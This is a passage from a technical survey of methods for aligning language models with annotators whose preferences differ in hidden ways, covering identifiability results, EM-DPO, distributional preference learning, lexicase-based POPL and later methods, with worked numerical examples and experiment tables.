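*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies the same question for annotators who choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. Each annotator's reward for an answer is θ · x, where x contains the features of the prompt and answer, and θ contains that annotator's weights. The distribution of θ in the population is identifiable if no other distribution would produce the same choice frequencies.

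With one binary comparison per annotator, the distribution of annotators' weights is not identifiable, even with infinitely many annotators. Suppose half of them have weights θ and the other half have the opposite weights, −θ. If the first half choose an answer with probability p, the other half choose it with probability 1 − p, so overall the annotators choose each answer in a pair half the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent.

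The same problem can arise when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose 60% of annotators have weights θ and 40% have −θ (own example). If annotators with weights θ choose an answer with probability p, the overall share choosing it is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. The share would be the same if 20% had weights θ and 80% were indifferent, since 0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2p. But in the mostly indifferent population, the best policy for the 20% dominates every policy that is worse for them, because nobody else has a preference. In the divided population, the best policy for the 60% and the best policy for the 40% are both Pareto optimal.

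A single choice among three answers can be enough. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in econometrics in 2012, which requires the following:

- Annotators choose from at least three answers.
- An annotator's weights are independent of the prompts and answers they see.
- The features of the answers can vary in every direction around zero.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it, as they are in normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

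Suppose, for example, that three answers score 2, 0 and −2 for one half of the evenly divided population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. Annotators then pick the middle answer 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

The theorem depends heavily on the linear reward. Because each annotator applies the same weights to every prompt, their choices about cooking also give information about their gardening preferences. A developer would need to know the right features, and real answers can't cover every direction around zero. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it can't be used to work out how many annotators are enough.

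Limiting the number of groups is another way to make them identifiable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that anonymous binary comparisons of at least five items almost always determine two Bradley-Terry groups and their sizes. Five items give ten pairwise frequencies for nine unknowns (four score differences per group and one group's share). Four items give only six frequencies for seven unknowns.

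If annotators make no mistakes and a developer knows that there are exactly two groups, with shares of 70% and 30%, the developer can tell from a 70–30 split on a pair which answer each group prefers. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have zero probability if the groups' scores and sizes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The exceptions include the opposed groups above. Separating groups that are nearly opposed would probably take an enormous amount of data.

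### Several comparisons per annotator

Knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator makes the problem much easier. Suppose again that half of the annotators have weights θ and half have −θ, and that everyone chooses the answer they prefer 90% of the time. Take two pairs in which θ favours a over b and c over d. Annotators who choose a will choose c 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Indifferent annotators would do so only half the time, so two comparisons per person are enough to rule out indifference.

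With enough comparisons, a developer can even estimate one person's weights from that person's choices alone. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the comparisons must cover at least as many independent directions as there are weights. They consider this unrealistic for large reward models, which would need a huge number of responses from each person.

A developer looking for groups can instead combine the choices of similar annotators. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies this for users who each make only a few comparisons. Its method first sorts users into approximate clusters, then estimates one set of scores per cluster. The five-country dataset mentioned earlier is suitable for this, with about 65 comparisons per annotator.

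### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm, EM-DPO, looks for groups and trains a policy for each at the same time. It combines direct preference optimisation with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures. The developer chooses the number of groups, K, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Make K copies of the starting model and give each group a share of 1/K.
2. For each annotator, multiply each group's share by the probability that its policy assigns to all of the annotator's choices. Rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives the annotator's probability of belonging to each group.
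3. Set each group's share to the average of its probabilities across annotators.
4. Retrain each group's policy on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by their probability of belonging to that group.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are two groups with equal shares (own example). An annotator has made three choices, to which the first group's policy assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second group's policy assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.336/(0.336 + 0.06) = 0.85. After only the first choice, that probability would have been 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. If the only other annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.25, the first group's new share is (0.85 + 0.25)/2 = 0.55.

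If the copies were identical at the start, every annotator would get the same probabilities and the copies would never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin by sorting annotators with a simpler clustering method. They warn that the result depends on this initial sorting and that the algorithm may converge to a poor solution.

A test of the theorem used simulated annotators with three personalities, who chose between short self-descriptions. Personalities P1 and P2 had exactly opposite weights, and each annotator responded only once. For each personality, the table shows how often the best of the trained policies ranked answers correctly.

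| Method | P1 (30%) | P2 (30%) | P3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The single policy does well only for P3, as expected if P1 and P2 cancel out, because the pairwise data then look as if they came from P3 and many indifferent people. Adding a third option helps P1 and P2 but slightly hurts P3, and the results remain far below those with known groups. Some of the improvement may come simply from the extra information in a choice among three, since a third option also helped a simpler clustering method that Chidambaram and colleagues tested.

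A second test used opinion polls to simulate annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per annotator. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy across the four countries, against 73.0% for a single policy and 74.0% for separate policies trained with the countries known. Its policies favoured the chosen answers by wider margins than the single policy did. But even perfect knowledge of the groups added only one point of accuracy, so this test provides little evidence about how well the algorithm finds them.

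If EM-DPO finds the right groups and fully trains a policy for each, every policy is optimal for its group under the usual penalty. Chidambaram and colleagues then combine the policies into one that minimises the largest regret of any group.

### Longer rankings

Annotators can also rank several answers. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that k groups, each following its own Plackett-Luce model, are not always identifiable if the rankings cover 2k − 1 answers or fewer. For two groups, four answers are enough.

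This doesn't contradict the theorem about choosing among three. Zhao and colleagues consider one fixed set of answers, to which each group can assign any scores. The linear model uses the same weights for every prompt, so choices from many different sets of three can be combined.

The limit also concerns the worst case. Zhao and colleagues show that with at least six answers, almost all mixtures remain identifiable with many more groups. With rankings of ten answers, some mixtures of six groups are not identifiable, but almost all mixtures of up to 24 groups are. They also urge caution about an earlier study that found four voting blocs in Irish election data with five candidates. Neither result guarantees that the mixture is identifiable with so few candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

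Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, illustrate the problem with four answers. In one population, half of the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If annotators rank only three of the answers, both populations give the same rankings, whichever three are chosen. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

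The MoPLEx method lengthens the rankings by generating extra answers with a language model and placing them below all the answers that annotators ranked. It then fits the groups by expectation–maximisation. To save computation, it calculates scores exactly for only a few answers and estimates the rest from how the scores change nearby.

Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on a dataset of rankings of four answers, each by one of four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, with the criterion hidden. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the correct criterion. Three methods based on binary comparisons, including EM-DPO, were correct about 27% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. On comparisons from 12 simulated demographic profiles, MoPLEx scored 57.1% and the other methods scored 18% to 20%.

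These are large improvements, but the generated answers may not be what makes the groups identifiable. Li and colleagues prove that the groups are identifiable when any answer, including a generated one, can be ranked first. In their actual data, the generated answers always come last because nobody judged them. Leaving these answers out reduced the accuracy of the predicted rankings on the four criteria only from 75.0% to 70.7%. Replacing the mixture with a single model reduced it further, to 65.5%.

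### Lasting disagreement and forced choices

Before looking for groups, a developer may want to know whether annotators have lasting differences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices can't settle this for any pair on which opinion is divided. An even split could mean that two groups have firm and opposite views, that everyone leans one way or the other at random, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to choose.

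Asking the same annotators the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from the other explanations. Saravanan and colleagues measure each annotator's average response on a scale from −1 (always b) to 1 (always a), and define lasting disagreement, τ, as the variance of these averages across annotators. They prove that

τ/2 = (disagreement between two annotators) − (disagreement of one annotator with themselves).

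If 75% of annotators always choose a and 25% always choose b, two random annotators disagree 37.5% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 0.75. If everyone chooses a with probability 0.75, two random annotators still disagree 37.5% of the time, but each annotator also contradicts themselves 37.5% of the time, so τ is 0.

In the three-day test described earlier, people contradicted themselves on 32% of comparisons. If different people disagreed on 40% of the same comparisons (an illustrative figure), the average τ would be only 0.16. An evenly split pair would have this τ if half of the annotators chose a 70% of the time and the other half chose it 30% of the time.

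Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference, so the two changes together distinguish all three explanations. The proofs assume that people without a preference choose at random when they can't abstain, and that each annotator's repeated answers are independent of one another. Annotators who remember and repeat their earlier answers would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

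Saravanan and colleagues tested their approach only on synthetic data, and it may need too many repetitions to be practical. In their simulated setting, their guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers to classify one question with 95% confidence, though the simulations used at most 64. Averaging over many questions would require far fewer pairs per question, but would show only whether lasting disagreement is common. Repeating questions also doesn't show whether the same people are in the minority from question to question, which requires linking each annotator's answers to different questions.

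### What annotator information buys

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines how much information about annotators is needed to train a policy that is optimal for the population. Anonymous comparisons can't identify that policy in general. The paper focuses on methods that train the policy directly, such as direct preference optimisation.

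Pairs of labels from the same person are enough to correct approximately for the gap between pooled scores and average rewards. In an example made up for this report, two groups of equal size value a above b by 0 and 3, an average lead of 1.5. The groups choose a over b 50% and 95% of the time, or 73% overall, and the usual method infers a lead of only 0.98 from that pooled figure. Shirali and colleagues use the paired labels to estimate how much the lead varies between people, and adjust the predicted frequency accordingly. With the true variance, their adjustment gives a lead of 1.59.

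In a simulation with three types of users, the average reward was highest near the two extremes. The usual method favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected method favoured the extremes.

If every group labels every pair, we can compute the average lead exactly from only the pairs on which all groups agree. Suppose two groups prefer a to b with probabilities 0.95 and 0.25, as in the earlier example about units of reward. Both choose a with probability 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375, and both choose b with probability 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. The ratio of these probabilities is 6.33, and its logarithm divided by the number of groups is 0.92, which is the average lead.

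This works because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, when all the groups agree, the odds that they chose a rather than b equal exp(the sum of the groups' leads). But the groups agree in only 27.5% of cases here, and the method discards the rest. With ten groups that each choose a 70% of the time, it would discard 97%. If two groups had completely firm and opposite views, they would never agree, and the method would have no data.

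Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods cannot avoid this waste. With more than three groups, any loss that leads to the population-optimal policy must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree, provided the loss depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the trained and starting policies. Such a loss compares answers only by the average lead. The average does not determine how often a particular group dissents, because that depends on how the leads differ between groups, and many combinations of leads have the same average.

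They tested the unanimity method by training an 8-billion-parameter language model on real chatbot responses, labelled by simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The policy agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. However, they kept regenerating each pair's labels until all three types of user agreed, so the test doesn't show what the discarded labels would cost in practice.

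Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model to each group, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data and can find the population-optimal policy, but it requires training and storing a model for each group, as well as group labels or some way to recover the groups.

### Detecting hidden context without recovering groups

A developer may settle for knowing where hidden context matters. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, this is a bell curve with mean μ(a) and variance σ²(a). The model predicts that annotators prefer a to b with probability

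Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training finds the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable. A second version gives each answer probabilities over a fixed set of possible scores.

If two answers have mean scores of 1 and 0, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 92% when both variances are 0.25, but 69% when both are 2. A smaller difference in means could also produce 69%, so the variances can't be inferred from one pair. But an answer that some people love and others hate will split opinion even when the alternative is clearly good or clearly bad. A high variance explains this pattern better than any single score.

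The overall measure of hidden context is

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of the variances).

This is the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. It fell from 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data to 0.53 on the mixture. The version with fixed scores gives 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets. Both versions detect the mixing, but 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one and a single criterion in the other, so a developer can't judge a dataset by a fixed threshold.

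Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to make a reward model more cautious. They ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each distribution instead of the mean. With fixed scores, this reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the model favoured the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, without changing its agreement with annotators about helpfulness. The ordinary reward model favoured the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreaks.

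A low r² doesn't prove that hidden groups exist, because random mistakes by annotators also increase the variances. The method also can't always find a compromise between groups. In the example at the start of this section, equal means reproduce every 50–50 split whatever the variances are, so the model provides no basis for choosing between A and B.

The method also doesn't track which annotators prefer which answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe this as a failure to account for "persistent annotator identity", meaning that the same person's hidden context affects many of their preferences. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Answers A and B are each worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, while answer C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. All three answers then have the same distribution of scores, 1 or 0 with equal probability.

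| Sequence | Value to the first group | Value to the second group | Total if scores are drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 0 | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25% |
| B, then C | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25% |

A developer who knows only the separate distributions can't tell a sequence that serves only one group from one that serves both equally, and so can't check whether another sequence dominates it. For example, a third sequence worth 1.5 to each group would dominate "B, then C" but not "A, then B".

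Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this doesn't matter for language models that produce a single output, because the risk of an output depends only on its own distribution of scores. But a chatbot answers many prompts, and if its answers always favor the same group, the other group bears all the losses, even though each answer looks equally controversial.

### Annotators on a continuous scale

People may not fall into distinct groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a model in which all annotators share a small number K of basic reward functions, and each annotator has their own K weights for combining them. The developer learns the functions and weights together from comparisons that record who made them. Adding a new annotator then only requires estimating their K weights, and Freedman cites a 2025 finding that ten comparisons are enough.

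*Preference Completion* (2015) gives a theoretical estimate for a similar model, in which r shared factors explain how all users score all items. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about r(1 + items/users) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient. With 5 shared factors, 1,000 items and 10,000 users, this is 5.5 comparisons per user, although the logarithmic factors could raise it considerably.

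The Pareto frontier would be hard to compute if every annotator were treated as a separate group, but the shared functions can simplify the problem. Suppose all the weights are non-negative and every basic function matters to at least one annotator. Each annotator's value is then a weighted sum of the K basic values, so the earlier argument about merging groups applies. Any policy that is Pareto optimal for the annotators is also Pareto optimal for the K basic functions, so a developer can restrict the search to policies that are Pareto optimal for those functions. The argument fails when weights can be negative, which Freedman allows in the experiments because some people may dislike what others value.

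## Searching for a set of Pareto-optimal policies with lexicase selection

A developer who can't recover the hidden groups might still train a set of policies that contains a good one for each group. Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), the method that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues justify with Theorem 1, searches for such a set without knowing how many groups there are or who made which comparison. In small experiments with two artificial groups, it found a policy or reward function for each group, while the baseline methods suited only one group. But many policies that suit no group are also Pareto optimal on the labels, and the search excludes them only if the model is too simple to represent them.

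### The algorithm

POPL maintains a population of candidates, which may be policies or reward functions. A reward function passes a label if it gives the preferred output the higher score. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create p candidates at random.
2. Shuffle all the labels into a random order.
3. Go through the labels in that order. At each label, discard the candidates that fail it. If every remaining candidate fails, skip the label.
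4. Stop when one candidate remains. If the labels run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random. Copy the winner into a new population.
5. Restore the full old population and repeat from step 2 until the new population has p members.
6. Add random noise to the parameters of every member, and start the next generation from step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 are lexicase selection, which Lee Spector proposed in 2012 for genetic programming. Genetic programming evolves computer programs through repeated selection and random change. Here, each label replaces a test case that a program should solve. The usual alternative is to rank candidates by their average result. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues point out in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) that averaging can eliminate a candidate that does poorly overall but is the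 best on a case that most others fail.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' pseudocode omits the restoration in step 5. Followed literally, it would make every later selection return the first winner or a candidate tied with it. In their description of the method, as in the standard algorithm in La Cava and colleagues, each selection starts from the whole population.

The following example (own example) has four candidates and three labels, two of which contradict each other.

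| Candidate | a over b | b over a | c over d |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| X | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Y | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Z | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Suppose the shuffled order is "b over a", "a over b", then "c over d". The label "b over a" removes W and X. Both Y and Z fail "a over b", so the algorithm skips that label. Then "c over d" removes Z, and Y enters the new population.

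The labels have six possible orders, all equally likely. W wins in the three where "a over b" comes before "b over a", and Y wins in the other three. X and Z never win. If one more annotator recorded "a over b", ranking policies by the number of labels they pass would always select W. Lexicase selection would still select Y a third of the time, because "b over a" would come before both copies of "a over b" in a third of the orders. On a single disputed pair, each side wins selections in proportion to its share of that pair's labels.

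Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also describe a version for noisy labels, in which a candidate's probability of passing a label depends on how likely the candidate is to make the recorded choice.

### What lexicase selection guarantees

La Cava and colleagues prove that no candidate in the population dominates a winner of lexicase selection. If candidate m dominates candidate n, then m survives every label that n survives, and n is eventually eliminated by a label that m passes and n fails. POPL's rule for skipping labels doesn't affect the proof, because candidates that all fail a label are tied for best on it.

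This argument requires each candidate's results to be fixed. In the version for noisy labels, m may fail a label by chance while n passes it, so a dominated candidate can sometimes win.

La Cava and colleagues also prove that a selected candidate must match or beat every other candidate on at least one measure. They describe such candidates as the corners of the Pareto frontier. For continuous measures, this requirement excludes most compromises. *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives* (Shahbandegan and Dolson, 2024) gives the example of choosing a car by quality and cost. Most buyers want something in between, but lexicase selection would select only the highest-quality car or the cheapest.

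Pass-or-fail labels make the condition much weaker, since a candidate is among the best on any label it passes. Every candidate that no other candidate dominates can win. If the labels it passes come first, only candidates that pass all of them remain, and none of these passes any other label. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about an even number of prompts, and each group labels every prompt once. The population contains each group's optimal policy and a compromise that follows one group on half of the prompts and the other group on the rest. The compromise wins 25% of selections, and each group's policy wins 37.5%.

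All of these guarantees are relative to the current population. If it contained only X and Z from the table, neither would dominate the other and both could win, although W dominates X and Y dominates Z. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that POPL doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality among all possible policies. They expect a large population to keep finding better candidates over many generations, but they don't prove that it will. In their pseudocode, POPL adds noise after the last selection, so the candidates it returns haven't themselves been selected.

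A group's policy can also disappear once POPL has found it, because a candidate that wins no selection in a generation is lost. If a candidate wins each selection with probability q, and each generation has S selections, the probability that it survives G generations is

(1 − (1 − q)^S)^G,

assuming that the rest of the population stays the same. Shahbandegan and Dolson use this formula to explain an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues with 100 objectives in direct conflict. With 512 candidates and 50,000 generations, lexicase selection kept candidates with the best possible score on only about 40 of the objectives. Non-dominated sorting, which selects by Pareto dominance directly, kept about 90. The formula gives a specialist in one of 46 objectives an even chance of surviving that long.

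POPL's synthetic experiment uses 100 candidates and 100 generations. With these settings, a candidate that wins 10% of selections has a 99.7% chance of surviving. The chance falls to 55% for a candidate that wins 5%, and a candidate that wins 2% almost certainly disappears. With 1,000 candidates, as in the language model experiment, a candidate that wins only 0.5% of selections has an even chance of surviving. Population size therefore limits how small a group POPL can serve. POPL also adds noise in every generation, which probably makes survival less likely than calculated.

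Non-dominated sorting isn't a practical replacement when each label is an objective. La Cava and colleagues explain that with so many objectives, almost no candidate dominates another, so dominance hardly guides the search. Having many objectives also causes a milder problem for lexicase selection. A label has the most influence when it comes first in the shuffle, and most labels rarely do when there are many more labels than selections. With 1,000 selections per generation and 86,000 labels, the size of the core helpfulness and harmlessness data, a given label has a 1.2% chance of coming first at least once in a generation. Over 100 generations, the chance is 69%.

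### Which preferences belong together

The shuffled labels carry no annotator identifiers, so selection cannot group preferences by annotator. In the earlier example of ten prompts on which two groups disagree, if the population contains all 1,024 combinations of answers, the group whose label comes first for each prompt determines the answer to that prompt. If the groups supply equal numbers of labels, every combination is selected equally often, and only 2 selections in 1,024 produce a policy that matches one group on all ten prompts.

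The result is worse for a minority group. If the majority supplies 80% of the labels on every prompt, its optimal policy is chosen in 11% of selections (0.8¹⁰). The minority's optimal policy is chosen in about one selection in ten million (0.2¹⁰), so it would soon die out.

Only the model's structure and its regularisation can prevent this. Suppose all ten disagreements are about length, and each candidate has a single weight for length. A candidate that favours the shorter answer to one prompt then favours it for all ten, so there are only two kinds of candidate. The first label in the shuffle determines which kind is selected, so the minority's policy is selected one time in five instead of one time in ten million.

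The restriction has to match how the groups differ. If the model can't represent what separates two groups, POPL can't find both of their policies. If it can represent many other distinctions as well, POPL will also find policies that combine the views of different groups.

This weakens one of the main arguments for POPL. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues criticise distributional preference learning for ignoring "persistent annotator identity". Each of POPL's candidates is a complete reward function or policy, so it can represent the fact that people who prefer A to B also tend to prefer B to C. But anonymous labels provide no evidence of this. EM-DPO learns it from data on which choices came from the same annotator.

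### Experiments with artificial groups

The synthetic experiment reuses Siththaranjan and colleagues' problem with options numbered from 0 to 1, where half of the annotators double the value of any option at or above 0.8 and the other half value it at zero. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues started with a neural network with random weights and used POPL to change only the last layer.

They compared POPL with Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REx), which also produces a large set of reward functions. B-REx takes a long random walk through the possible reward functions and visits each in proportion to its probability given the labels, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

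All the reward functions in POPL's final population rose up to 0.8, but beyond that point some fell and others continued to rise. To choose one for each group, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a set of comparisons, 2% of the size of the training set, that they knew came from that group. The functions they chose from POPL's population reflected the preferences of both groups, while those they chose from the B-REx sample reflected only the preferences of the group that doubles the value of high options.

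B-REx multiplies probabilities over the whole dataset, which turns a slim majority into near certainty. Suppose one group gives 510 labels on disputed pairs and another gives 490 (own example). Each group's reward function gives its own group's labels a probability of 0.9 and the other group's labels 0.1. The majority's function is then 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, times as probable as the minority's. A function that gives every label a probability of 0.5 would be more probable than either, but it would ignore both groups' preferences. With only the two groups' functions in the population, lexicase selection would choose the majority's 51% of the time and the minority's 49%.

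In the grid experiment, a simulated agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible through one of two doors. One group prefers the top door and the other prefers the bottom door. The alternative method, MultiCPL, repeats Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning to produce 500 policies. Both methods started with a network trained to imitate example behaviour, changed only its last layer, and took about the same time to run. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then picked the ten best policies for each group, which again required knowing what the group preferred.

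Maps of the squares the agent visited show that POPL's set included policies suited to each group. The MultiCPL set had no optimal policy for one of the groups. But MultiCPL is a weak baseline, because all 500 policies start from the same network and minimise the same pooled loss, so they can differ only through chance during training.

Both problems are also easy in that the groups differ on a single issue, which leaves few ways to combine their views. In the grid, for instance, an efficient agent uses one door or the other. Neither experiment tests whether POPL can find a group's policy when the groups disagree about many unrelated issues.

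A February 2025 version of the paper adds an experiment in which a robot has to trade speed against safety. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues present the experiment's results only as plots.

### The Llama-2-7b reward model

The largest experiment again uses the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7b as a reward model on such data. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues kept all of this model except its last layer and evolved 1,000 candidate last layers for 100 generations. They then drew 100 reward functions at random from the final population and averaged their scores for each response. A cautious version used the 10th percentile of the 100 scores instead of the average, so a response needed a good score from about 90 of the functions to do well.

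The tests on jailbreaks and helpfulness were the same as before. All the methods in the table learned from the combined data.

| Method | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional preference learning, bell curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional preference learning, fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
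| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| B-REx | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx, cautious | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL favours the harmful response less often than the standard reward model does, but it agrees with annotators slightly less about helpfulness. A developer could make a similar trade more simply by using the standard model on most pairs and a model trained only on harmlessness data on the rest. The harmlessness model favours the harmful response 3.7% of the time and agrees with annotators about helpfulness 49.5% of the time. If it were used on a random 11% of pairs, agreement about helpfulness would fall to POPL's 66.1%, but the harmful response would still be favoured 22.7% of the time. POPL's rate of 17.6% is clearly better, and POPL doesn't need labels showing which comparisons are about harmlessness.

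Cautious distributional preference learning with fixed scores beats both versions of POPL on both measures, so it Pareto-dominates them, although its lead in helpfulness over ordinary POPL is only 0.1 points. POPL's advantage is convenience, since it can reuse an existing reward model and takes less than an hour on a single GPU, whereas distributional preference learning requires training a new reward model with a different kind of output.

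The experiment doesn't test POPL's main purpose, because averaging 100 reward functions, or taking a low percentile, produces one score for everybody. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues don't report whether the set contained one function that measured helpfulness well and another that measured harmlessness well, so the results can't show that POPL recovered the two criteria.

The frozen layers also limit what POPL can find, because they provide the features and come from a model that learned a single score for everyone. If two hidden groups care about a distinction that those features don't capture, no last layer can represent their disagreement.

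In all the experiments, the experimenters created the groups, so they knew in advance what the groups were. POPL's search needs no group labels, but choosing a policy for a particular group or user still requires some comparisons from them. This is much less work than labelling a whole dataset, and a new user could make a few comparisons before using the system. But if nobody has identified a group, nobody can collect those comparisons or check whether the set contains a suitable policy for it.

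### Later methods

No one seems to have independently replicated POPL's experiments. Its most direct successors train with gradients, evolve larger parts of a model, or look for hidden groups in other ways.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues named the lack of gradients as a major limitation. Random noise is an inefficient way to improve a model with billions of parameters, because most random changes make it worse. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient-based method, VPO. Like lexicase selection, it aims to keep candidates that are best under different priorities. A language model writes several answers to a prompt in one go, and each answer gets several rewards. VPO draws random weights for these rewards, finds the best answer in the set for each draw, and trains the model to maximise the average reward of these best answers.

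To see how this encourages variety, suppose the two components are the A-first and C-first groups' rewards (own example). Let w, the weight on the A-first group's reward, be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let B be worth 0.6 to both groups.

| Answers in the set | Average reward of the best answer |
|---|---|
| A and A | 0.50 |
| B and B | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.68 |
| A and C | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 0.76 |

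The best pair therefore contains each group's favourite, and B is a useful third answer. If B were worth 0.4, it would add nothing, because no weights would favour it. In general, VPO rewards a set for containing answers that maximise some weighted sum. These are the same answers that maximising weighted sums could find in the earlier analysis of group values.

On a test of reading comprehension, VPO scored 0.832 for the best of 30 answers, compared with 0.728 for standard training on a single combined reward. On UltraFeedback, a chatbot dataset where the five components of the reward nearly agreed with each other, VPO did no better than methods that used a single reward, and sometimes did worse. It also did worse than standard training on a coding test when the model had only one attempt.

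VPO can't replace POPL for hidden groups, because it needs the separate rewards in advance. To use each group's reward function as a component, the developer would first have to find the groups. Using each label as a component wouldn't work directly either, since a label applies only to its own pair of outputs.

Other researchers have applied evolution to more than the last layer. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of 32 adapters, small sets of extra weights, for a language model with 7 billion parameters. It selects adapters by non-dominated sorting on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The evolved set covered a median of 82.5% of the preference categories tested, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, a gradient-based method. This suggests that a search without gradients can work across many layers of a language model, although the test used only three objectives, all known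 in advance. *EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues) also proposes evolution for training on different people's preferences. Large-scale evolution needs only a single score from each computer, so different computers can use different people's preferences.

*MGPO* (2026) describes a protein design algorithm that applies lexicase selection to several known rewards and a measure of novelty. Because these scores are continuous, exact ties are rare, and strict selection would usually leave only one candidate after the first measure. The algorithm therefore keeps every candidate whose score is within some tolerance of the best. Shahbandegan and Dolson found that such a tolerance makes lexicase selection somewhat less reliable when objectives conflict strongly, especially if the tolerance is fixed instead of adapting to the spread of scores.

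For hidden groups, a method's assumptions about the data matter more than whether it uses gradients. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of K Bradley-Terry reward models, weighted according to the prompt. This can help if the prompt indicates which group probably labelled it, but the developer has to choose K.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of reward functions without annotator identifiers or predefined groups. For every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If 30% of annotators prefer a to b, for example, 30% of the functions should score a higher. The set therefore represents minorities proportionately on each pair, but training doesn't ensure that any one function matches a whole group's preferences across pairs.

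In the earlier example, two populations of annotators both split evenly on every pair. A set of functions with one population's rankings would be perfectly calibrated for the other population, but none of the functions would match the ranking of any annotator in it. If POPL's population contained all six possible rankings, lexicase selection would choose each equally often. The two rankings held by the annotators being modeled would probably survive, along with four that none of them hold.

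## Choosing one policy for all groups

A developer who has found a suitable policy or reward function for each group often still has to deploy a single policy for everyone. Maximising the average or the product of the group values gives a Pareto-optimal policy under mild conditions, but maximising the lowest value or minimising the largest regret may not. These objectives also need more information than anonymous comparisons contain, so most guarantees assume that someone has recorded or estimated each annotator's group.

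### Four objectives

The average objective gives the population-optimal policy. The Nash objective maximises the product of the group values. The max-min objective maximises the lowest group value. The min-max-regret objective minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the highest value any policy could give it minus the value it gets.

Each of the four objectives can lead to a different choice of policy. Suppose two groups are equal in size and a developer can choose any of four policies or a random mixture of them (own example).

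| Policy | Group values | Average | Product | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0.15) | 0.575 | 0.150 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
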